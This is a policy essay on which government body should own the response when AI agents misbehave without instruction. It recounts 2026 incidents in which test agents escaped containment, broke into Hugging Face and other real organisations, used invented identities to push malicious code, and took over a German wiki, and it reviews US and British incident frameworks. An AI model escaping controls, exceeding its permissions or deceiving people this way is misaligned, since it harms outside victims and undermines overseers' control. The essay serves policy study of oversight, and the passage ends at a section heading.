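# Which government body should lead the response when an AI system misbehaves on its own

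## What is autonomous AI misbehaviour, and what does owning the response involve?

Autonomous AI misbehaviour is harmful or unauthorised action by an AI system that no person directed and no attacker caused. It became a practical matter for governments as AI agents spread. These systems pair a language model with software tools so that the model can run code, browse the web, send messages or move money in pursuit of a goal. An agent may work for hours without anyone watching each step, and it sometimes does things that nobody asked for or would have allowed. One example is the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by an OpenAI system. After such an event, some public body has to take the report, judge the danger, make sure the system stops and find out why it acted that way. Most frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models,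 are based in the United States, where several bodies have a plausible claim to that job. Their counterparts in Britain and the European Union do too.

Since October 2026 the US government has had an official term for the problem, "SI control incident". It comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of voluntary recommendations by the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the name President Trump is campaigning for people to use in place of "AI" (Hendrix, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, 2026). The label does not indicate how capable a system is. Because of the same campaign, the government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),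 appears in recent federal documents as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The agencies define a control incident as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator has imposed to limit the task or keep it under human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The policies can be implicit, so an agent can breach a limit that nobody wrote down. An agent that disables its own monitoring on a developer's test machine has caused a control incident even if it affects nothing else and harms no one outside. The agencies define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

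NSA (2026) used a narrower definition when it announced the guidance, covering only significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The disabled monitor might not count under that definition. The broader definition is more useful for deciding who should respond, because an agent that evades its controls without hurting anyone is a warning, and a body that waits for damage will miss it.

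Loss of control is the severe form of autonomous misbehaviour. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some cases are adversarial, meaning the system works to undermine human control. Gruetzemacher calls others accidental, such as when many agents interact too fast for people to intervene. An agent that leaves a test environment but stops once engineers cut its access has misbehaved without causing a loss of control in this sense.

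### Attack, misuse and ordinary fault

In an attack on an AI system, someone else corrupts or hijacks it. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page then mails out its owner's files. NIST, NSA and CISA treat this action as instructed, because an adversary supplied the instruction, even though it looks to the owner as if the agent acted by itself. They say the same of a model in which someone has deliberately planted a back door. A large part of the response in these cases is finding the person responsible.

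Misuse occurs when a system does what its user wants and the user wants something harmful. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) gives the example of a state that runs hacking operations through several accounts with an AI provider. Even if an agent carried out nearly all of a hacking campaign without supervision, it would still be misuse if a person chose the purpose. It starts to become misbehaviour only where the agent goes beyond what that person wanted.

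An ordinary software fault is an error in code, data or configuration that makes a program do the wrong thing, as when a payroll system pays everyone twice because somebody loaded the same file twice. The line between such faults and misbehaviour is less clear. A chatbot that invents a court case has malfunctioned, but it has not got round any control, so it is closer to the payroll error than to an agent that borrows an employee's password to finish a job. The agent picks its own steps towards a goal, may pick different ones next time, and can try to get round a barrier in its way. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to design their controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. Fault and misbehaviour can therefore occur together, and the agencies' examples of control incidents include an agent exploiting a misconfiguration.

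Officials may not know at first which of these they are facing. On 13 November 2026, while a reported telecommunications failure kept all US flights grounded, a reporter asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin whether AI might be involved. Mullin, as Hendrix recounts, replied that nobody could rule anything out at that point. A stolen file could have been taken by a foreign spy service, a dishonest customer or an AI agent with a badly worded task, and investigators may need days to tell which from the logs. Whoever takes the first call has to be able to tell such cases apart or pass them on quickly.

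### Two federal categories, and a gap in them

Federal work on AI incidents began with a different distinction. At a workshop in May 2026, Raunak of NIST and Cihon of CAISI proposed two working categories. "AI under attack" covers events that jeopardise, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems that it enables or creates, or of the information on them. Examples include model theft, poisoned training data and prompt injection. "Misuse or malfunction" covers incidents in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm, and could be limited to certain harms, such as those to national security and public safety. Raunak and Cihon describe AI as the object of an attack and the subject of a misuse or malfunction.

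Autonomous misbehaviour falls under "misuse or malfunction" in the proposal, which did not name it separately. The proposal's examples of malfunction were hallucinations (confident false statements), sycophancy that encourages users' delusions, operational failures in places such as critical infrastructure, and "reward hacking and specification gaming", in which a system meets its goal as literally stated but in a way its designers did not intend. Reward hacking comes closest to autonomous misbehaviour, but a model can game a test score without acting outside the test, and an agent can exceed its permissions while pursuing exactly the goal its operator intended. An official who filed reports under these headings would group an agent that broke into a hospital's computer systems with a chatbot that flatters people. The working definition also requires harm, so it excludes near-misses.

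Other federal schemes had the same gap. SecurityWeek's *CISA Rolls Out New Guidelines to Mitigate AI Risks* reports an earlier scheme in which the cybersecurity agency divided AI risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) lists three roles for AI in a cybersecurity incident: target, deceiver and force-multiplier. The deceiver and the force-multiplier can each serve either an attacker or a defender, but the list doesn't include a system that serves neither. This omission would be expected from cybersecurity specialists, because their incidents usually involve an adversary.

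The October guidance filled the gap five months later, and a footnote explains how the new term relates to the old ones. A control incident is defined by its source, an AI system, whereas a cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, a computer system or the information on it. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network. But an agent that makes unauthorised payments, contacts outsiders without permission or moves machinery in unapproved ways has caused a control incident that may not involve a cybersecurity incident. By November the wording had changed elsewhere too. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions", with unintended actions now a separate item.

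### The tasks in a response

Suppose an AI agent that a developer is testing finds a way onto the internet, guesses a password at a hospital and runs part of its task on the hospital's servers. The response would have roughly the following parts.

| Task | What it would look like in the hospital case |
|---|---|
| Receive the report | The developer's security team phones a government duty officer and describes what the agent did. |
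| Judge severity | Specialists read the agent's logs to see whether it reached patient records and whether any copy of it is still running. |
| Contain | The developer halts the agent and cancels its passwords while the hospital cuts the connection. |
| Help victims | A technical team helps the hospital to restore its servers and check them for anything the agent left behind. |
| Investigate the cause | Investigators run the same model in a sealed copy of the test and look for what led it outside. |
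| Order corrective action | An authority forbids the developer to resume such tests until it has closed the gap. |
| Inform the public | An official publishes an account that other developers and other hospitals can use to check their own systems. |

The developer would do much of this itself. The ten practices in NIST, NSA and CISA's guidance run from preparation through detection, response and recovery to reporting, and "Notify Government" is only the ninth. The guidance recommends, but does not order, that a developer verify and strengthen containment before restarting its agents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) confirms that the guidance is voluntary, so the developer decides when it has done enough. The agencies also ask each organisation to set its own criteria and scoring for severity, and list severity scores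 as future work, so two companies could rate the same escape differently.

Receiving a report and responding to it are different tasks, though people often conflate them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, distinguished the two in slides for the May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It describes reporting as a formal, one-way notice, typically sent from company to authority after the event, whereas response happens in real time and in both directions. The Forum warns against "assuming reporting mandates substitute for response capability". An industry body has its own reasons to be wary of mandates, but the warning is sound because a government can require every developer to report incidents and still have nobody able to help when they do.

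The Forum also warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. By contrast, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. These positions conflict less than they appear to if the first notice can be brief, because an agency that may have to help stop a running system needs to know about the incident within hours but can wait for the explanation.

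Brennen (2026) reports in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* that understanding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, and concludes that every system needs a short-term containment plan, prepared before deployment, to cover that period. Containment therefore has to begin before anyone knows the cause, and perhaps before anyone knows how serious the event is. Gruetzemacher argues that in catastrophic cases responders must remove the threat before they relax containment, or they will merely restore the conditions they started with. Someone has to decide when the threat has been removed and containment can be relaxed.

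### What a lead agency is

The lead agency is the government body that owns the response, meaning that it answers for all of it, even the parts that others carry out. It need not do every task itself, since no single body is likely to be the best at reading model logs, rebuilding a hospital's servers and drafting a legal order. Brennen, writing for organisations that use AI, similarly says that a sound incident policy should state separately who takes part in the response, who makes decisions during it and who is accountable for it.

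Accountability matters most when the tasks conflict. In the hospital case, the investigators want the servers left untouched as evidence, while the hospital wants them wiped and back in service by the evening. Or the developer's engineers may want to watch the agent for another hour to learn what it is trying to do, while the victim wants it cut off now. Brennen's list includes this choice between surveillance and interdiction as something to settle in advance. If five agencies each have one task and none is responsible for the whole response, each can do its task properly and the decision can still go unmade. In November 2026, NIST still listed clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. That work concerns companies and their customers, and the division of labour within government is a further question.

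### Three tests for a candidate

Technical capacity is the staff, tools, computing power and access that a body needs to understand a misbehaving model and help stop it. Legal authority is the body's power to demand reports, documents or access to systems, to impose penalties, and to issue emergency orders, which are binding instructions to a developer to slow, restrict or shut down a model. A fairly full set of powers might resemble the 2025 incident-regime proposal, which would require the 24-hour notice and empower the agency to coordinate emergency containment and obtain information about the cause. Fit is how well the body's mission, speed and reach match the incident.

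A body can be strong in some of these qualities and weak in others. Its capacity comes from hiring, equipment and working relations with developers, its authority from statute, and its fit from its existing purpose. A laboratory could reproduce the agent's behaviour within a day but have no right to demand the logs it needs, while a regulator with that right might employ nobody who can read them. A police force could have warrants and good analysts but still be a poor fit if its procedures aim at a conviction next year and the agent is still running. An authority that supervises hospitals lacks reach, because it has power over the victim in the example but not over the developer. Missing authority is easier to fix than missing capacity, because a legislature can grant a power in a single act but cannot create a team of experienced model investigators that way.

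### The candidates

AI safety institutes are government centres that study and test advanced models. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has CAISI, part of NIST in the Commerce Department. In March 2026, CAISI's focus areas included deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries (NIST, 2026).

CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, is part of the Department of Homeland Security and helps public bodies and companies defend their networks and recover from intrusions. The defence, intelligence and law enforcement candidates include the Department of War (formerly Defense), the FBI and the NSA. The FBI investigates computer crime. The NSA gathers foreign signals intelligence, works on cybersecurity and now has a Super Intelligence Security Center.

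Regulators write and enforce binding rules. Some cover one industry, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aviation. Others could cover AI as a whole, a role the European Commission has for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

The remaining candidate is a body created for the purpose. One model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. In 2021, the workshop behind the Belfer Center's *Learning from Cyber Incidents* considered how to build a similar investigator for cyber incidents.

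## What happened in the incidents of 2026, and which officials were told?

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute each disclosed that AI agents had acted against outsiders without being instructed to. The most serious cases began during cybersecurity tests, in which a model must break into a computer system set up for the purpose. The agents went on to attack real organisations or people. Testers switch off some safeguards in these tests to measure the most that a model can do.

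### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release, on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. The agents had no direct access to the internet, but from 8 July they reached it through a flaw in a software service inside the test environment. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the problems, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems to look for them.

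Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which its staff detected in the week of 13 July. They closed the flaws that the agents had used and rebuilt the affected machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company did not know whose model was behind it. It had reported the incident to "law enforcement agencies", which it did not name.

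By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, collected passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took some internal data. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update to its first public statement that the agents had also used accounts on four other services.

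OpenAI did not connect its agents with the breach until 20 July, nine days after the break-in began and a week after it ended. On 17 July its staff contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert about odd activity inside OpenAI's research systems. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in and had found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation. OpenAI publicly disclosed the connection on 21 July.

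In its statement that day, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the 19 July alert, but the alert concerned a different part of the agents' activity. Linking the agents to the breach required the victim's evidence.

The delay occurred despite several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded the software service, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. They made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders handling that episode did not know how significant the other team's observations in May were. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road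 ahead* (2026) adds that its monitors for models' written reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face could remove the agents from its servers but could not switch them off. They kept running at OpenAI, where between 13 and 19 July they turned to the company's internal network and gained control of a research cluster. OpenAI began stopping the tests after the alert on 19 July. By 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of research models was shut down, but on 29 July staff found one more version still in use.

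Less is known about which officials were told. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed its agent's activity only after somebody had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, could not establish whether or when Hugging Face had told the FBI, which declined to comment. An official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington the following week and was expected to meet officials from the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents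 hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

None of these accounts describes a public body helping to contain the agents. OpenAI's August summary names the security firm CrowdStrike and the AI research organisations METR and Redwood Research as outside investigators, but mentions no government agency.

### Three more cases at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin a review of 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July. Staff stopped all cybersecurity tests that day, when they saw signs that a model might have reached the internet, and by the next day they had found three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in each incident a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding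 between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open.

In the most harmful case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. The model attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, a model published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used. In the third case, the model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped by itself.

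The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so some of the activity went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, three days after finding the incidents. The two it initially managed to reach had not noticed anything. As far as Anthropic's account shows, no person intervened during any of the attacks, although the package registry's automatic security systems removed the malicious package. Anthropic does not mention telling any public body.

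### The British institute's own test

AISI's incident is unusual because a government body was running the agents. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge across 122 runs and deliberately let them access the open internet. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions beyond the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

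AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that tried to place malicious code in a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used invented identities to press one of them to approve the change. It also sent real people messages and files, some with harmful code. A maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it in a protected environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it acknowledges that some actions had limited effects and that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

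On the morning of 28 July, about three days after the behaviour began, the institute's security team received an alert about unusual outgoing traffic. Within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI told GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and warn the users the agent had contacted. According to Out-Law, a legal news service that drew on the institute's technical report, AISI briefed authorities including the National Cyber Security Centre the same day. AISI published its findings on 4 August.

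This was the quickest response of the summer, but it came from a competent operator dealing with its own machines. AISI did not have to obtain logs from a reluctant company or persuade anyone to halt a test. It was also investigating itself, and it has said it intends to have METR carry out an independent review.

### A German wiki and US government websites

Also on 4 August, OpenAI disclosed two more incidents, including one in which a model had broken into a real website (Constantin 2026, *An AI agent faked identities to plant malware*). In a larger case, which became public in September, a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a communally edited German website during the spring and used it to exchange messages. Nolan (2026) writes in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it, and that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

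OpenAI treated the Hugging Face event as a security incident, with a conventional response and prompt publication. It regarded the wiki activity as misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intend, and of a kind it had already described in its research. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI explained that neither it nor the industry has a standard for reporting misalignment that does not look like a security incident. The people who ran the wiki had lost control of their site, however OpenAI classified the activity. The European Commission later confirmed that it had received a report on the episode from OpenAI, but PYMNTS notes that the Commission did not say when.

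On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways, which it had discovered during a continuing review of its models' behaviour. The agents had read public information on two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and public data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agents used SEC credentials, accessed non-public information or changed the SEC's data or systems, according to the Associated Press account carried by CBS News, *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*.

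Reading a public web page is minor compared with the other incidents, and it might not count as a control incident unless the agents had broken some limit on their task. The discovery was still awkward for a government that might have expected to spot such visits itself. In August, former officials and security experts had warned in Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) that old systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI could all give AI agents a way into federal networks.

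The official side of the record is thin for all five cases.

| Incident | Time before the operator understood it | Public bodies known to have heard | What they are known to have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Nine days from the start of the break-in | Unnamed law enforcement agencies, by 16 July; the White House science adviser, date unknown | The White House monitored events |
| Anthropic's three cases | Up to about three months | None named | Nothing known |
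| AISI's test | About three days | The National Cyber Security Centre and others, on 28 July | Not established |
| German wiki | Not established; some staff knew for weeks before it became public | The European Commission, date unknown | Confirmed receipt of a report |
| US government websites | Not established | Not established | Not established |

### Where victims turn first

Hugging Face went to law enforcement because it believed it was the victim of a crime. An intruder had stolen credentials and moved through its network, and its staff assumed that an attacker had either tampered with a commercial model or picked an unrestricted one. They had no evidence that the attack had happened without anyone ordering it. Only OpenAI could establish that, and it did not yet know.

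Hugging Face's reasoning would apply to most victims of a break-in by an AI agent, though one company's choice is slim evidence about victims in general. The organisations that Claude attacked told nobody because they had noticed nothing. A hospital or bank that does find an intruder will report it to whichever authority it normally calls about hacks. It is unlikely to think of an AI testing centre, even if that centre is the only public body able to interpret the agent's behaviour. Whichever body leads will therefore depend on the police and cybersecurity agencies to recognise such cases and pass them on.

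The developer's report will probably arrive through a different channel from the victim's, and perhaps much later. In July the victim's complaint and the developer's alert came three days apart, and the two companies matched them by comparing stolen credentials. A public body holding both could have done the same, and might have done so sooner if OpenAI had also reported the events of 27 June and 5 July, when agents had got round its controls but had not yet broken into Hugging Face. A duty to report only actual harm to outsiders would not have covered either event.

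After the breach was traced to an OpenAI test, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. A police investigation into whether anyone had committed a crime would not necessarily address whether the model was safe to run again.

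### What the incidents demanded of government

Someone with authority over the developer needed to ask whether the agents had stopped, because Hugging Face could not find out. OpenAI alone decided to let the test continue on 27 June and to resume testing on 7 July, and both decisions turned out badly. An outside official might not have chosen better with the same information, but would have had less interest in keeping the tests on schedule.

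Victims needed technical help within hours. Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. The models' safety filters blocked much of the work because the material looked like an attack. Hugging Face then used an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which it could run on its own computers. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to models with fewer restrictions. A responding agency could arrange such access in advance and provide it to victims with fewer engineers than Hugging Face.

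Other victims did not know they were victims and had to be told. Anthropic could not at first reach one of the three organisations that its models had broken into. A national cybersecurity body with existing contacts might have reached it more easily. A call from such a body is also easier to believe than a message from an unfamiliar company saying that its AI has accessed the recipient's database.

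The July disclosures also showed that a prompt warning can uncover earlier incidents. Two days after OpenAI published, Anthropic started the search that revealed incidents going back to April. It did so voluntarily and urged other developers to do the same. A government body could have made the same request of every frontier developer on 22 July and asked each for an answer.

Finally, the public needed an account that did not depend on the companies involved. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the main histories of their own incidents and arranged the outside reviews. Officials who wanted more information had to request it by letter. On 4 August a group of State attorneys general (2026) asked OpenAI to preserve its records and warned that it might have broken state and federal law. On 2 September Congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released the logs he had requested.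 A week later Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited new evidence that the agents' activity had been wider than OpenAI had disclosed, and reports that the company had restricted independent auditing.

*Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that policymakers often learn of serious incidents only when companies choose to disclose them. It calls for compulsory reporting, which some bills in Congress would introduce. It also cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who says companies feel more pressure to disclose an incident that has hurt a third party than one that stayed inside their own systems. The wiki case suggests that even then there may not be enough pressure if the third party is small and does not know whom to blame.

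### Were these failures of test security?

Anthropic judged its own incidents in July "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its task and tools. In this view, the people running the tests had left a way out of the test environment and told the model that everything outside was part of the exercise. If the same is true of the other incidents, governments need better security standards for AI testing and have less reason to prepare for systems that escape control.

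All the break-ins described in detail occurred in tests with reduced safeguards, so they are poor evidence of how often a customer's agent would break into systems. Anthropic's models had instructions to attack a target and false information about where they were. AISI had given its agents open internet access without specifically telling them to leave real people alone. OpenAI later found that the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product.

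OpenAI's agents got through a barrier by exploiting a flaw that its makers did not know about, and some of them wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised. Other agents in the same environment declined to take part, which suggests that the setting alone did not cause the behaviour. In all four runs of Anthropic's worst case, the model's reasoning identified the company as real, but this did not lead it to stop in any of them. AISI's agent sometimes went beyond the test even when it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

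By the end of August, Anthropic had changed its explanation. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the company's own incidents and AISI's to poor operational security and also to two alignment problems: the models tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and they were willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The company was still investigating, but this explanation is more convincing than the July one, because weak security explains how the agents reached outsiders but not why they deceived or robbed them.

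The distinction matters most when the developer wants to start again. A security engineer can confirm that a network connection is closed, but it takes people who study how models behave to judge whether the model will look for another. On 27 June OpenAI's responders correctly traced a security alert to a routine test of hacking ability, so they let the test run.

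## Who leads today in the United States and Britain?

When Hugging Face reported its break-in to law enforcement, it did what hacked companies in the United States normally do. Three federal agencies each lead one part of the response to a cyber incident, and none leads the whole. Since 2025 the White House has assigned further AI tasks, mostly to prepare for incidents or prevent them, but it has not publicly named a body to take charge when an AI system misbehaves. In Britain, the rule is that a single department leads in any emergency. For an AI incident that would most likely be the technology department, although the rule leaves this open to dispute.

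### The American scheme for cyber incidents

President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41) in July 2016 to settle which agency does what after a cyber incident. The Justice Department, acting through the FBI, leads the threat response, which means investigating and stopping whoever caused the incident. The Department of Homeland Security, now acting through CISA, leads the asset response, which means helping the victim protect and restore its systems. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies, leads intelligence support and pulls together what those agencies know about the threat. A private victim remains in charge of its own repairs and decisions. The government stays informed about them but typically takes no part.

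Under the directive, the first agency to learn of an incident must quickly tell the others, so a victim should not need to know which one to call. The agencies can also form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group for a "significant" incident, which is one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. The FBI, CISA and the intelligence director's office formed such a group in December 2020, with support from the NSA, after Russian spies entered government networks through SolarWinds software. Members use the group to agree on a plan, but it does not change their legal powers or give any of them authority over the others.

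PPD-41 appears to still be in force, as there is no public sign that President Trump has revoked it. The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which sets out the scheme in more detail, also dates from 2016. CISA's *NCIRP Update Public Comment Draft* (2025) kept the same four lines of effort: asset response, threat response, intelligence support and the response of the affected entity. The government does not seem to have published a final version, so the 2016 plan is probably still in effect. CISA described even the draft as a flexible structure and "not a step-by-step instruction manual".

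### When the intruder is a company's own model

The Hugging Face break-in fits PPD-41's definition of a cyber incident, which covers events on or through a network that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems or the information on them. The directive would have applied from the first phone call, when everyone still assumed a human was behind the break-in.

| Line of effort | Lead | Ordinary intrusion | Intrusion by a developer's test agents |
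|---|---|---|---|
| Threat response | FBI | Identify the hackers and disrupt them | Trace the agents to the developer and get the developer to stop them |
| Asset response | CISA | Help the victim to remove the intruder and recover | Do the same, and perhaps help the developer as well |
| Intelligence support | Director of National Intelligence | Share what is known about the group responsible | Help to rule out a foreign state |
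| Affected entity's response | The company itself | Repair its own network | The victim repairs its network, and the developer decides what to do with its agents |

The response would begin much as it does for any hack. The FBI would collect evidence at Hugging Face and try to link the intrusion to others, while CISA offered technical help. The intelligence agencies would check whether the methods matched those of a foreign government. That check would have been somewhat useful in July, before anyone had traced the intruder to OpenAI's tests.

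The investigation would become harder once it led to OpenAI, because the company would then be the FBI's main witness, possibly a suspect, and the only party able to shut the agents down. Its lawyers would probably review whatever it gave investigators, which could cause delays when somebody needs to read the agents' logs the same night. OpenAI was also a victim of sorts, because its agents had taken control of one of its own research clusters. CISA could have offered help to both companies, but either could have declined it.

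PPD-41's biggest weakness in such a case is that it leaves a private company in charge of its own response. This makes sense for a victim, which knows its own network and suffers most of the harm from a bad decision. But OpenAI's decisions to keep testing despite warnings also concerned its own systems, and they harmed other companies. The FBI, whose task is to deal with the immediate threat, would have good reason to ask for a halt, but the directive gives it no new power to order one.

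None of the four lines of effort includes finding out why a model acted as it did or whether it is safe to run again. CAISI might be able to answer those questions, but it has no role in the scheme, which dates from 2016, before CAISI existed.

Some autonomous misbehaviour, such as an unauthorised payment, may fall outside PPD-41 because it endangers no computer system. Other incidents would qualify but be too small to warrant a coordination group. Johnson reports that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have happened over the summer of 2026. A committee of senior officials suits a rare crisis like SolarWinds but could not examine that many cases.

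### The AI Action Plan

In the passage that Raunak and Cihon showed their workshop, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends adding AI incident response to "existing incident response doctrine and best-practices" for both government and business. NIST, including CAISI, would lead this by working with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that standards, response frameworks and response teams' equipment take account of AI. That equipment includes the "fly-away kit", a set of portable tools that a team carries to a victim's site.

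The plan also calls for changes to CISA's playbooks for federal agencies, so that an agency's security chief would consult CAISI, among others, during an incident involving AI. CAISI would therefore have an advisory role, but the plan doesn't put it in charge of the people handling the incident.

In May 2026, ten months later, this work was still at an early stage. Raunak and Cihon proposed starting with two projects, one to update cybersecurity practices for attacks on AI and another to write recommendations for misuse and malfunction. They were still asking participants whether existing guidance was sufficient and whether AI incidents differed from other incidents. Both questions were reasonable at the time, but the second had been answered by the end of July.

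### Executive Order 14409 and the Treasury

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about five weeks before OpenAI's agents got out. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the order's main purposes as speeding up the use of advanced AI in cybersecurity, setting up a voluntary framework for dealing with the developers of "covered frontier models", and prioritizing enforcement against AI-enabled cybercrime. The enforcement priority concerns people who use AI to commit crimes, so it adds little when no person intended a crime.

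The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* creates a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let intruders into computer systems. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for these flaws, confirms them, and sets priorities for fixing them and distributing the patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. George Franco's 2026 essay in Small Wars Journal, *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability*, identifies the Treasury as the lead. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes a working group of the Treasury, the NSA and CISA.

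The Treasury is an unusual choice to lead a cybersecurity body, but concern about banks may explain it. According to Franco, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell held an urgent meeting with bank chief executives on 7 April about Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

The clearinghouse could still help after an incident by distributing patches. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through software that other companies also used, and those companies needed a patch for it. But distributing a patch is a small part of a response, and the Treasury's role does not include helping the companies the agents attacked or judging whether the agents are still running.

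The same three bodies run the framework for frontier models. According to heise online, they are to develop a secret benchmark to decide which models the framework covers, and the NSA will test models against that benchmark. Developers can ask in advance whether a model in development is likely to be covered. Franco describes a voluntary government review of up to 30 days before a developer deploys a covered model. A review at that stage would have missed the danger in July, because OpenAI's models did their damage during testing.

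The public cannot tell whether the framework gives any agency a part in responding to incidents. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August but had no plans to publish it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president on 9 September to release the document. Keeping the benchmark secret is defensible, since a developer who knew it could train a model to score below the threshold. Secrecy is harder to justify for a contact list or a division of duties, which a victim would need to know about before an incident.

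The order also covers the government's own defences. According to Lawfare, it directs the Defense Department and the committee responsible for national security systems to prioritise defending their networks within 30 days. The personnel office has 60 days to expand a programme for hiring cybersecurity specialists. These measures may increase the number of people who can help in an AI incident, but they do not specify who would direct those people.

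### The September accord and the October task force

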